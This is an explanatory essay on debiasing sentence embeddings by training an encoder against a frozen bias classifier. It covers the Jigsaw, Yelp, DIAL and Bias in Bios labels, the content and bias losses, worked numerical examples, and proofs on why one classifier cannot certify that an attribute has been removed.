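# Debiasing a sentence embedding against a frozen bias classifier, and what it costs in content

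## Sentence embeddings, bias labels and what removing bias means

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a computer model produces to represent a sentence. Software uses embeddings to search, sort and rewrite text, but they can contain information that users would rather leave out, such as gendered wording or the author's race. Debiasing an embedding means replacing it with one that lacks the unwanted property (the attribute) but keeps everything else (the content).

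Tokpo and Calders (2022), in *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling*, debias embeddings as one step in a system that rewrites gender-biased text. In their example, "The event was kid-friendly for all the mothers working in the company", the rewrite should replace "mothers" with "parents". Systems that delete the gendered word and predict a replacement from the surrounding words can produce "children", which is just as neutral but would mean that children work in the company.

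The example requires both neutral wording and the original meaning, and either is trivial to achieve without the other. Even "parents" loses some information, because the original said that these employees were women. Tokpo and Calders count that fact as bias, but someone who wanted to know how many women the company employs would count it as content. In practice, whoever labelled the training data decides which it is.

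After deleting a word, the system mixes an embedding of the original sentence into the numbers it uses to pick a replacement, so that the choice depends on the deleted word. But this embedding can also carry the gender of "mothers" and push the choice back towards a gendered word. A debiased embedding is meant to prevent this.

### Vectors, encoders and classifiers

The easiest case is a single word. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied embeddings that give each word a vector, an ordered list of 300 numbers, learned from which words occur together in Google News articles. Words with similar meanings tend to get vectors that lie close together. Differences between vectors can also carry meaning. For example, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king".

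An encoder is a model that turns a sentence into an embedding. Tokpo and Calders use BERT, a language model that produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and average these vectors to get the sentence embedding. The original embedding, z, contains both content and bias. The encoder being trained produces the debiased embedding, ẑ.

To check how near ẑ has stayed to z, researchers often use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

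cos(z, ẑ) = (z · ẑ) / (‖z‖ ‖ẑ‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. For z = (3, 4) and ẑ = (4, 3), the top is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Doubling ẑ to (8, 6) leaves the similarity at 0.96, because it depends only on direction. Cosine similarity indicates how much meaning was kept only to the extent that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

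A classifier takes a vector and returns a probability for each possible label, such as "biased" and "neutral". Its cross-entropy loss on a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the target label. If the target is "neutral" and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30, so the loss is much higher for a confident mistake than for an uncertain prediction. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model, to lower the average loss.

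A frozen model's weights no longer change, but the model can still be used to train another one. One can calculate how a frozen classifier's loss would change if each number in its input vector changed slightly, then use the result to adjust the encoder that produced the vector. Tokpo and Calders train their encoder this way, setting the target to "neutral" for every sentence and adding a second loss that keeps ẑ close to z.

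### Three things called bias

Researchers in this area use "bias" to mean at least three different things, and a method that addresses one may leave the others unchanged.

One sense of bias is wording that annotators have marked as biased or gendered, like "mothers" in the example. Another is evidence in a text of who wrote it. Reddy and Knight (2016), in *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing*, give the tweet "OMG I'm sooooo excited!!!", which doesn't mention gender. Most classifiers would still guess that a woman wrote it, because of the exclamation marks, the stretched vowel and "omg". A third sense is stereotyped associations that a model has learned from its training text. In the embeddings that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined, the arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".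 "Receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", although none of these words refers to a gender. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, explicitly distinguish the last two senses, saying that they are concerned with sensitive information about individual authors and not with stereotyped associations a model has learned.

Four datasets supply most of the labels in the experiments on this subject, and they do not all stand for the same sense.

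**Jigsaw** represents gendered wording. According to its dataset card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, the comments come from a plug-in that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, paid raters to label 450,000 of them for identity, with questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" The answers record only whether a gender is mentioned. Tokpo and Calders, however, describe the labels as marking bias towards or against particular groups. They put comments with a male or female label of at least 0.5 in the biased class and draw the neutral class from the rest. One of their "biased" inputs contains no stereotype and expresses the hope that "the man learned his lesson to slow down and buckle up".

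The raters separately judged whether comments were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a conversation. About 15% of the comments that refer to men and 14% of those that refer to women were toxic, against 8% of all comments. Toxicity is not the same as bias, but the figures suggest that the "biased" class consists largely of ordinary remarks that mention a man or a woman. An encoder trained on these labels learns to remove mentions of gender. A sexist remark with no gendered word could count as neutral under these labels.

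In the **Yelp** data, bias means traces of the author's gender. Reddy and Knight inferred the gender of Yelp reviewers from their first names, using the US list of baby names for 1990 and keeping a name only if more than 80% of the babies who had it were of one gender. Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2018), in *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation*, then split the reviews into sentences and removed neutral ones, such as "thank you", and any whose estimated likelihood of coming from one gender was below 0.7. The remaining sentences are more gendered than ordinary reviews and have no neutral class, so Tokpo and Calders, who took their Yelp data from this version, try to make sentences by women look like sentences by men. Some of the traces are content rather than style, and removing them changes what a review is about. Among the words that Reddy and Knight found most typical of female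 reviewers are "hubby", "leggings" and "pedi", and among those most typical of men are "wifey", "corvette" and "firearms".

**DIAL**, a collection of 59.2 million tweets, is also used to study traces of the author, in this case race. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, did not know the race of any user, so they fitted a statistical model that combines the words in the tweets with census figures for the small area (typically 600 to 3,000 people) from which each tweet came. They call the census figures a "rough proxy" for the author's demographics, and they point out that many African-Americans do not speak African-American English, while some of its speakers are not African-American. Elazar and Goldberg kept only the tweets to which the model assigned a category with more than 80% confidence. They describe the result as an extreme case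 in which language predicts the label very well, as one would expect when the words helped to produce the label. A classifier that recovers "race" from a DIAL embedding has recovered a dialect, and its accuracy is little guide to how well one could infer the race of authors in general.

**Bias in Bios** (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to stereotyped associations. It collects 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and takes each subject's gender from the pronouns in the text. The label therefore describes the subject of the biography, who may not have written it. The task is to predict the occupation, and the worry is that a model will learn to associate nurses with women and surgeons with men. For people in the same occupation, a classifier is right at different rates for women and men. Deleting first names and pronouns narrows this gap but does not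 close it.

All the gender labels in these experiments are binary. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that this erases people who do not fit the assumption, and Tokpo and Calders call it an obvious limitation of their work, which they attribute to a lack of data. Raters of the Jigsaw comments could also choose "transgender" or "other gender". About 2,500 comments carry the transgender label, compared with about 53,000 for women, and Tokpo and Calders do not make clear whether such comments count as neutral in their experiments. They acknowledge that the annotation for each task defines what "biased" and "neutral" mean, so explicit gender terms may be a fault in a recruitment text but welcome in a discussion of sexism.

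### From a gender direction to three meanings of "removed"

Earlier methods treated gender as a direction in the embedding space. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences between the vectors of paired words such as "she" and "he", found the direction these differences share, and removed each gender-neutral word's component along that direction. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) extended the method to sentences as Sent-Debias in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*. They put gendered word pairs into sentences from five text collections, estimated a few gender directions from the resulting embeddings, and removed the components along those directions from new sentence embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) had already argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that such methods mostly hide the bias in word embeddings, because a newly trained classifier can still find it.

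The strength of that objection depends on what "removed" means. In the narrowest sense, bias is removed when one particular classifier labels the new vector neutral, which successful training against a frozen classifier achieves. Suppose that every embedding consists of two numbers, both +1 for sentences that mention a woman and −1 for all others. The frozen classifier uses only the first number and returns "neutral" when it is −1. An encoder can then set the first number to −1 everywhere and leave the second unchanged. The frozen classifier returns "neutral" every time, but a new classifier trained on the same vectors recovers every label from the second number. Real encoders need not behave like this, but one cannot tell from the frozen classifier's output whether they do. Elazar and Goldberg therefore define removal through new classifiers: an attribute has leaked if one can train a classifier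 to predict it from the vector with better than chance accuracy, and is guarded otherwise.

In a broader sense, bias is removed when no classifier in a given family can predict the attribute. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) calls this guardedness. The most studied family is linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results. In *LEACE* (2023), a vector linearly guards an attribute if, for every convex loss (such as cross-entropy), no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This holds exactly when every group has the same average vector.

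Two groups can have the same average embedding and still differ greatly. Suppose the embedding is a single number, equally often −1 and +1 for one group and equally often −2 and +2 for the other. Both groups average zero, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on equal numbers from each can do no better than answer "50%" every time. A classifier that first squares the number separates the groups perfectly. Even a hand-chosen cut-off that assigns everything above 1.5 to the second group gets three cases in four right, because equal averages limit how far a linear classifier can reduce its expected loss, not how many cases it can get right.

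The most demanding sense is statistical independence, which means that the vectors have the same distribution in every group, so no classifier of any kind can beat chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of image embeddings, stresses that linear guardedness does not imply independence, and so tests its own vectors with nonlinear attackers. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that existing methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers, and presents a method designed to capture nonlinear dependence as well. Experiments can refute independence more easily than they can establish it, because one classifier that beats chance is enough to refute it, and a different kind of classifier might succeed where those tested have failed.

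Independence does not guarantee that the classifier will label an embedding neutral either. If an encoder gave every sentence the same strongly female vector, the embedding would be independent of gender, but the frozen classifier would label none of the sentences neutral. Independence is also not always desirable. He and colleagues point out that when a task label and a sensitive attribute are correlated, the task label alone reveals some information about the attribute. If most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, an embedding that still identifies the nurses cannot be independent of gender.

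## How an encoder is trained against a frozen bias classifier

Tokpo and Calders aim to remove bias only in the narrowest sense, which is that one particular classifier labels the vector neutral. The obvious training data for a system that rewrites sentences is pairs of a biased sentence and its neutral version, but large collections of such pairs are rare. Tokpo and Calders had only separate sets of sentences labelled biased or neutral, so they relied on a classifier trained on these labels. It can partly make up for the missing neutral versions by scoring how neutral any candidate is.

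### From a biased sentence to a neutral one

The system starts by finding the words to replace. Tokpo and Calders fine-tune BERT on their own data to classify whole sentences as biased or neutral. They then use LIME to estimate how much each word contributed to the classification.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction of any classifier. For text, LIME makes many copies of the sentence, removes random words from each, and runs the classifier on them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the words that remain. The fit gives closer copies more weight, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a copy's distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. Each word's coefficient estimates its influence on the classifier's output. If removing "mothers" from the sentence about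 the company event sharply lowers the probability of "biased", but removing "event" hardly changes it, "mothers" gets a large coefficient and "event" gets one near zero. Tokpo and Calders replace every word that scores above 0.1 with a mask symbol.

LIME finds the words that a classifier relies on, which might not be words a person would call biased. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it had classified one post by words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A rewriting system built on a classifier like that would mask harmless words. Rewriting systems can also leave gendered words in place. In one of Tokpo and Calders's examples, "the man learned his lesson" becomes "the driver learned his lesson", so the reader still knows that the driver is a man. Either "his" scored too low to be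 masked or the system put it back.

A second BERT model, the Token Embedder, turns the masked sentence into one vector per token. Tokpo and Calders train it on unbiased texts by hiding about 20% of the words at random and having it predict them from the rest. The loss is −Σ log P(hidden word | visible words), summed over the hidden words. After training, the vector at a masked position contains information about which words would fit there. In the company example, both "parents" and "children" would fit, and the masked sentence gives little basis for choosing between them.

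The Latent-content Encoder, another BERT model, supplies the missing information. It takes the original, unmasked sentence as input and averages its token vectors to produce ẑ.

Finally, the Token Decoder, a single-layer network, averages ẑ with the vector at each masked position and converts the result into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. All masked positions receive the same ẑ, so any information that distinguishes them must come from the Token Embedder.

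### The two losses

Tokpo and Calders train the Latent-content Encoder using two other models, which they train beforehand and freeze. The Source Content Encoder turns the unmasked sentence into z, the original embedding. The Bias Detector takes ẑ and returns the probabilities of "biased" and "neutral".

The content loss compares the new vector with the original:

L_sim = (1/N) Σⱼ (cos(ẑⱼ, zⱼ) − 1)²

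Here N is the number of sentences and j indexes them. The loss for one sentence is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 4 if they point in opposite directions. Squaring keeps the loss very small for small changes of direction. It is 0.01 at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.0001 at a cosine of 0.99.

The bias loss is the Bias Detector's cross-entropy, with "neutral" as the target for every sentence:

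L_acc = −Σⱼ log P(neutral | ẑⱼ)

It approaches zero as the Bias Detector becomes certain that the vectors are neutral, and it has no upper limit. The dual objective is a weighted sum:

L = (1 − λ) L_sim + λ L_acc

At λ = 0, the encoder would learn to reproduce the direction of z, including the bias. At λ = 1, training would ignore content, so the encoder could give every sentence the same neutral vector. Tokpo and Calders chose λ = 0.5 after trying some values and left a fuller discussion of tuning to future work. They started the encoder from the weights of SBERT, a version of BERT designed to give similar sentences similar embeddings.

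The printed formulas average the content loss over sentences but sum the bias loss. If training follows them literally and uses batches of 32 sentences, the bias loss has 32 times the weight, relative to the content loss, that it would have if both were averaged. The effect of λ = 0.5 therefore depends on how many sentences are summed.

### How the gradient reaches the encoder

Each training step computes z, ẑ and the total loss for a batch of sentences. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each of the encoder's weights changed, and adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The bias loss depends on the encoder's weights, θ, only through ẑ, so the chain rule splits its gradient in two:

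∂L_acc/∂θ = (∂L_acc/∂ẑ) × (∂ẑ/∂θ)

Each of the 768 entries in the factor ∂L_acc/∂ẑ gives the effect on the bias loss of a small increase in the corresponding number in ẑ. Calculating this factor requires the Bias Detector's weights but does not change them. The factor ∂ẑ/∂θ describes how ẑ responds to changes in the encoder's weights. Because ẑ is an average of token vectors, backpropagation first divides the correction equally among the sentence's tokens, so "company" receives as much of it as "mothers". Backpropagation then carries the correction back through the layers of BERT, where the effects on different tokens can diverge.

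For a simple classifier, one can write out the first factor. Suppose P(neutral) = sigmoid(b + w·ẑ), where w is a fixed vector of weights, b is a constant, and sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Then:

∂L_acc/∂ẑ = −(1 − P(neutral)) w

Training pushes ẑ in the direction of w, strongly while the probability of "neutral" is low and more weakly as that probability approaches 1. It does not correct gender information at right angles to w. The real Bias Detector is a BERT model that Tokpo and Calders fine-tuned, and its gradient can point in different directions for different vectors. But the gradient still reflects only what this one classifier responds to.

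Tokpo and Calders do not explain how the Bias Detector, a BERT model, receives a single vector instead of the usual series of tokens, or which vectors they used to train it. The choice of training vectors matters because classifiers are most reliable on inputs that resemble their training data, and the encoder is learning to produce vectors unlike those of the original biased sentences. The Bias Detector might classify such a vector as neutral only because its training data contained nothing similar.

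### Training the decoder

The Token Decoder has its own dual objective. Tokpo and Calders train it only on neutral texts, hiding some words and penalising it when it gives the original words a low probability. This reconstruction loss is L_dec = −Σ log P(original word | averaged vector).

During this training the decoder receives z instead of ẑ, because its task is to recover the exact words of the input. A neutral sentence should have little bias in z anyway. But when the finished system rewrites a biased sentence, the decoder receives ẑ, which was not used to train it. The content loss may therefore also help by keeping ẑ similar to the vectors the decoder was trained on.

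A pretrained classifier also scores the complete output sentence, xₐ, and Tokpo and Calders add its loss with a weight of γ:

L_TD = (1 − γ) L_dec + γ (−log P(neutral | xₐ))

They set γ to 0.3 for the Jigsaw comments and 0.7 for the Yelp reviews, where the target label is "male" instead of "neutral".

Here the gradient meets an obstacle that does not arise for the encoder. The numbers in ẑ can change by tiny amounts, but a sentence consists of separate words, and no word is a tiny step away from "mothers". Choosing a single word therefore breaks the chain of derivatives from the classifier back to the decoder. Tokpo and Calders get around this with soft sampling, which Prabhumoye and colleagues had used, as had Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Mask and Infill*. Instead of one word, the classifier receives a blend of words in proportions given by

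softmax(o/τ)

where o is the list of scores for all the words in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how evenly they are spread. If "parents", "children" and "mothers" score 2, 1 and 0, and there are no other words, a temperature of 1 gives them shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5 the share of "parents" rises to 87%. The shares change smoothly with the scores, so the gradient can pass through them.

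Prabhumoye and colleagues lower the temperature as training proceeds, which brings the blend closer to a single word. Tokpo and Calders keep it at 1. However, a neutral blend may not produce a neutral sentence. A classifier might score a mixture of 40% "mothers", 35% "fathers" and 25% "parents" as balanced, although its most likely word is "mothers".

Wu and colleagues showed how much a pretrained classifier can influence a decoder of this kind. Their system changes the sentiment of reviews by masking words such as "terrible" and filling the gaps. Its objective adds a sentiment classifier's loss to a reconstruction loss. On Yelp reviews, adding the classifier raised the share of outputs with the desired sentiment from 43.5% to 97.3%, while BLEU, which measures overlap with human rewrites, fell only from 15.3 to 14.4.

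### What freezing does

Freezing the Source Content Encoder gives the content loss a fixed target. If both encoders could change, they could learn to give every sentence the same neutral vector. The cosine similarity would then be 1 and the Bias Detector would return "neutral", so both losses would be close to zero even though the vectors contained none of the sentences' content.

The Bias Detector needs a similar safeguard. If its weights changed to lower the same loss as the encoder's, it could learn to classify everything as neutral. Another option is to keep training it on the true labels while the encoder learns to defeat it, as Elazar and Goldberg do with a co-trained adversary. Each model's updates then change the other's objective, and *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) describes such training as often unstable. With a frozen Bias Detector, the same ẑ always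 gets the same bias loss, so the encoder minimises a fixed function and losses from different stages of training are directly comparable.

Because the Bias Detector is frozen, it can't adapt as the encoder changes, so gender information can survive in features that the detector doesn't use. The content loss even discourages removing this information, because the loss increases as ẑ moves away from z.

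Tokpo and Calders list adversarial learning among possible improvements for future work. Tokpo's 2024 thesis, *Assessing and mitigating bias in natural language systems*, reports that some techniques for debiasing language models hide bias instead of resolving it. That finding comes from a study of other methods, not the Latent-content Encoder, but it concerns the same risk.

Freezing z creates a separate problem because the content loss pulls back into ẑ whatever the bias loss removes. Tokpo and Calders use z as the target for content alone, although they say it contains both the content and the "biased style" of the sentence.

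### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the two losses. Each embedding is a pair of numbers, (content, gender), with length 1. A positive gender number represents wording about women. The original vector is z = (0.8, 0.6), the frozen classifier computes P(neutral) = sigmoid(2 − 6 × gender), and λ is 0.5. Because there is only one sentence, summing and averaging the losses give the same result.

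| Debiased vector ẑ | Cosine with z | Content loss | P(neutral) | Bias loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6), unchanged | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| (1, 0), gender removed | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| (0.99, −0.12), lowest total | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Removing the gender number cuts the total loss by a factor of more than ten but raises the content loss from 0 to 0.04. The content loss rises even though the content number increases from 0.8 to 1 to keep the vector's length at 1. For vectors of this length, the cosine with z is 0.8 × content + 0.6 × gender, so a positive gender number raises the similarity, and only z itself, with its gender number of 0.6, has a content loss of zero. If the target had been (1, 0), removing gender would not have increased the content loss.

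At least in this example, the two losses conflict because of the choice of target, not because of any connection between content and gender. Wu and colleagues avoid a similar conflict by giving the decoder the original sentiment label separately when it reconstructs a review.

A λ of 0.5 does not give the two losses equal influence, because they have different scales. Moving from z to (1, 0) adds 0.04 to the content loss and subtracts 1.66 from the bias loss, about 41 times as much. The two vectors would have the same total loss only if λ were about 0.024. Weights are also hard to compare across systems. Prabhumoye and colleagues multiplied their classifier's loss by 15, but this does not mean they gave style 15 times the priority that Tokpo and Calders did.

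A loss influences training through its gradient, so a large loss can have a small influence. In *D2ML* (2026), a study of models for screening small molecules, one task accounted for 82.2% of the total loss but only 14.5% of the summed gradient sizes in the part of the model the tasks shared.

In the worked example, though, the bias loss also has the larger gradient at first. The content loss is at its minimum at z, so its gradient there is zero and the bias loss alone determines the first step. Moving the vector against the gradient with a step size of 0.1 and then rescaling it to length 1 gives about (0.92, 0.40). P(neutral) rises from 0.17 to 0.40, while the content loss rises only to 0.0007. Even at (1, 0), the gradient of the bias loss is about three times as large as that of the content loss.

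The total is therefore lowest past zero, at a gender number of about −0.12. This classifier scores a lower gender number as more neutral, however low it gets. That suits the Yelp task, where the target is "male". On the Jigsaw data, where the biased class includes wording about men as well as women, a good classifier should start to score the embedding as biased again if it goes far enough past zero.

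The example also depends on keeping the length at 1. Without that rule, the encoder could shrink z to (0.008, 0.006) without changing its direction. The content loss would be 0, P(neutral) would be about 0.88, and the total loss would be about 0.066, lower than at (1, 0). But gender would be as large relative to content as before, and a new classifier could scale the numbers back up and use them. BERT rescales its token vectors in its last layer, which leaves less room for this kind of shrinking, but the example shows that the total loss can be low while the original gender information is intact.

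Gender is likely to be a much smaller part of a real embedding. If its number in z were 0.1 instead of 0.6, removing it would add only 0.000025 to the content loss. Removing any other detail of the same size would add the same amount, even if the detail mattered to the reader, such as whether the event was for parents or children. This is because cosine similarity depends on a feature's size in the vector, not its importance to the meaning. The content loss may therefore do little to preserve such details when the bias loss pushes ẑ away from z.

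When one model trains on several tasks, the losses often have different scales. *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) notes that simply adding such losses is often not enough. *Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) tests one remedy, dividing each loss by its value in an earlier training run. Dividing by the current value would fail in the worked example, because the content loss starts at zero. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) describes methods that adjust the weights during training, for instance according to how fast each loss is falling. Such methods could make λ easier to interpret, but someone would still have to decide how much content to give up for a more neutral vector.

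### Other ways to write the two terms

Other methods use neither the biased z as the content target nor a frozen classifier as the measure of bias. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *FairFil*, leave the original encoder frozen and train a small network, the filter, which turns its embeddings into debiased ones. For each sentence they make a copy with the gendered words swapped, so that "He is good at playing his basketball" becomes "She is good at playing her basketball". The filter turns the pair into two vectors, d and d′. The content term, which training maximises, rewards the filter when d matches its own swapped copy better than it matches the copies of other sentences:

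I_NCE = (1/N) Σᵢ log [exp g(dᵢ, d′ᵢ) / ((1/N) Σⱼ exp g(dᵢ, d′ⱼ))]

Training also adjusts the function g, which scores how well two vectors match. Since the members of a pair share their content but differ in gender, keeping gender information does little to help the filter produce matching vectors, while keeping the shared content does help.

The bias term estimates how much d reveals about w, the embedding of a gendered word in the sentence:

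I_CLUB = (1/N) Σᵢ [log q(wᵢ | dᵢ) − (1/N) Σⱼ log q(wⱼ | dᵢ)]

Here q is a network that predicts w from d. The bias term, I_CLUB, is high when q gives the gendered word from d's own sentence a higher probability than those from other sentences. The total loss is −I_NCE + β I_CLUB, where β is the weight on the bias term. Cheng and colleagues update q with every batch, so their measure of bias changes along with the filter. Tokpo and Calders instead freeze the measure of bias while they train the encoder.

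Most of the debiasing in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the content term. They measured bias with an association test that compares, for example, how close male and female names are to words about careers and families. A score of zero means no difference. Training with the content term alone reduced BERT's average score from 0.354 to 0.179, and adding the bias term reduced it to 0.150. Preserving content did not have to conflict with reducing this kind of bias once the content target no longer favoured one gender.

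Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding*, do not try to remove gender completely. They argue that the embedding of a text about a father raising a child should still contain the information that he is a father. Their method starts from male, female and neutral versions of the same text and requires the male and female embeddings to be equally far from the neutral one. For two genders, and leaving out a constant factor, the bias loss is

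L_bias = |s(male, neutral) − s(female, neutral)|

where s(A, B) = exp(−‖A − B‖²/(2ρ²)) is close to 1 for nearby embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by ρ. The content loss is the distance between the neutral text's new embedding and its original one:

L_rep = ‖f(neutral) − f_original(neutral)‖

The total loss is L_bias + β L_rep, where β here is the weight on the content loss, L_rep. The content loss keeps only neutral texts near their original embeddings, so it never trains the encoder to restore gendered wording. When Deng and colleagues raised β from 0 to 1.5, a score for general language ability rose from 64.4 to 84.3, but a stereotype score moved from 51.0 to 57.6, further from the ideal of 50.

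The embeddings of a sentence's male and female versions can be equally far from that of the neutral version and still leak gender perfectly. If the neutral version has a gender number of 0, the male version −0.5 and the female version +0.5, the bias loss is zero, yet a linear classifier can separate the two genders without error. By the standard of guardedness, no gender information has been removed. Deng and colleagues would accept this outcome, since they want the embeddings to carry equal amounts of gender information, not necessarily none.

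Both methods also depend on good counterparts for gendered texts. Cheng and colleagues take theirs from word lists and assume that all the bias comes from the listed words. Deng and colleagues had large language models write the different versions. In a check against lists of gendered words, all three versions were correct in 82% to 83% of cases. One of their published examples calls Néstor Kirchner, a male former president of Argentina, "her wife and predecessor".

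Tokpo and Calders need only labelled sentences, so they can apply their method where no counterpart exists. In the Yelp data, "leggings" is a sign that a woman wrote the review, but the word has no male equivalent.

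## What can be proved about removal and its cost

A "neutral" label from the frozen Bias Detector does not guarantee any limit on how much information about the attribute remains in the debiased vectors. Some methods do have a proven limit, but they use a different objective. Other proofs show when removing an attribute must also remove some content.

### Why one classifier cannot certify removal

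Mutual information measures how much one learns about the attribute, S, by seeing the debiased vector, ẑ. It is the difference between two uncertainties:

I(ẑ; S) = H(S) − H(S | ẑ)

The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the vector. If half the sentences are gendered, H(S) is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The conditional entropy H(S | ẑ) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the vector. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the vector and the attribute are independent.

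Calculating H(S | ẑ) would require the true probability of each label for every possible vector, which nobody knows. A classifier, q, provides estimates of these probabilities. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the classifier's average cross-entropy into two parts:

cross-entropy of q = H(S | ẑ) + average KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the cross-entropy is never lower than H(S | ẑ). It follows that

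I(ẑ; S) ≥ H(S) − cross-entropy of q

This cross-entropy is calculated on the true labels, whereas the bias loss uses "neutral" as the target for every sentence. If a classifier reaches a cross-entropy of 0.1 on the balanced data, the vectors retain at least 0.59 nats of information about the label. If it reaches 0.69, the lower bound is zero, which holds for any vectors, so the information may be absent or the classifier may be bad at finding it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex it is.

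Training an encoder to defeat a classifier pushes down this lower bound, but the mutual information doesn't necessarily fall with it. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to co-trained adversaries in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, warning that the gap between the bound and the true value "can be arbitrarily bad" when the adversary comes from a restricted set of classifiers. A co-trained adversary keeps learning, which tends to narrow the gap, but with a frozen classifier the encoder can widen it by moving vectors to places where the classifier's probabilities are wrong.

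Gupta and colleagues found hidden information of this kind in vectors made from census and health records. For some adversarial methods, a new classifier trained directly on the vectors could not predict the attribute. After standard scaling, which gives each number in the vector an average of 0 and a variance of 1, a classifier no more complex than the original adversary predicted it easily. Scaling adds no information about the attribute, so the original vectors must already have contained it.

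An upper bound on mutual information would be more useful. For this reason, *FairEnc* (2026), a study of glaucoma detection, prefers CLUB, the same kind of estimate that Cheng and colleagues use in their bias term. However, CLUB is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if its network q gives the true conditional probabilities, which a trained network only approximates.

A reliable upper bound on mutual information would also limit the attribute's effect on later decisions. Gupta and colleagues prove that lower mutual information reduces the maximum possible difference between two groups' selection rates, whatever rule makes the decision from the vector. For two groups of equal size, Fano's inequality, which relates information to prediction error, implies that a difference of 20 percentage points requires at least 0.02 nats. Keeping the information below that level would therefore rule out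 such a difference, even for decision rules that nobody has tested.

### A neutral sentence in the worked example

In the worked example, the gendered sentence started at (0.8, 0.6) and reached its lowest total loss at a gender number of about −0.12. Suppose the encoder also receives a neutral sentence, (1, 0), and can place each sentence wherever that sentence's own loss is lowest. Because this classifier scores lower gender numbers as more neutral, training also moves the neutral sentence, to a gender number near −0.40.

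| Sentence | Gender number before | Gender number after | P(neutral) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered | 0.60 | −0.12 | 0.94 |
| Neutral | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.99 |

The frozen classifier labels both sentences neutral, but a new classifier with a threshold at −0.26 separates them without error. If the two sentences are equally common in the data, the vectors still contain all 0.69 nats of information about the attribute. The frozen classifier's cross-entropy on the true labels is about 1.40, because it assigns a high probability to the wrong label for the gendered sentence. Its lower bound on the information is therefore about −0.7, which is useless because mutual information cannot be negative.

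The frozen classifier's outputs are 0.94 and 0.99, so moving its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.97 would separate the sentences. The encoder therefore did not need to store gender in a feature that the classifier does not use.

This happens because the bias loss pushes each sentence separately toward the label "neutral" and never compares the two groups, which would be necessary to enforce independence. The content loss also keeps each ẑ close to its original vector z, and the original vectors differ by gender.

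A heavier bias loss does not solve the problem. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the sentences to about −0.36 and −0.57, which are still easy to separate. At λ = 1 both end at −1, but the content number is then zero. A classifier that scores zero as the most neutral value would not help either. The neutral sentence would stay at zero, and the gendered one would stop slightly above it, where the pulls of the two losses balance. Variation among real sentences within each group could blur such a small difference, but the objective does not ensure that it does.

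### Adding more criteria

Training against several frozen classifiers instead of one still cannot certify that two groups have the same distribution. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of tests can do so, where each test checks whether some function of the data has the same average in both groups. If the distributions differ, some other function has different averages, however many tests the data have passed.

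The proof is geometric. In a suitable space of functions, one vector represents the whole difference between the groups, and each test corresponds to a direction. The data pass a test when its direction is at right angles to the difference vector. But one test lies along the difference vector itself, and the data fail that test unless the difference is zero.

The remaining difference may be small if the tests are well chosen. Matsui Smola and Smola used as tests the directions in which the data vary most. On COMPAS, a dataset about defendants in US courts, the remaining difference was too small to measure after two tests. A frozen bias classifier is not chosen this way, and its loss does not require equal averages.

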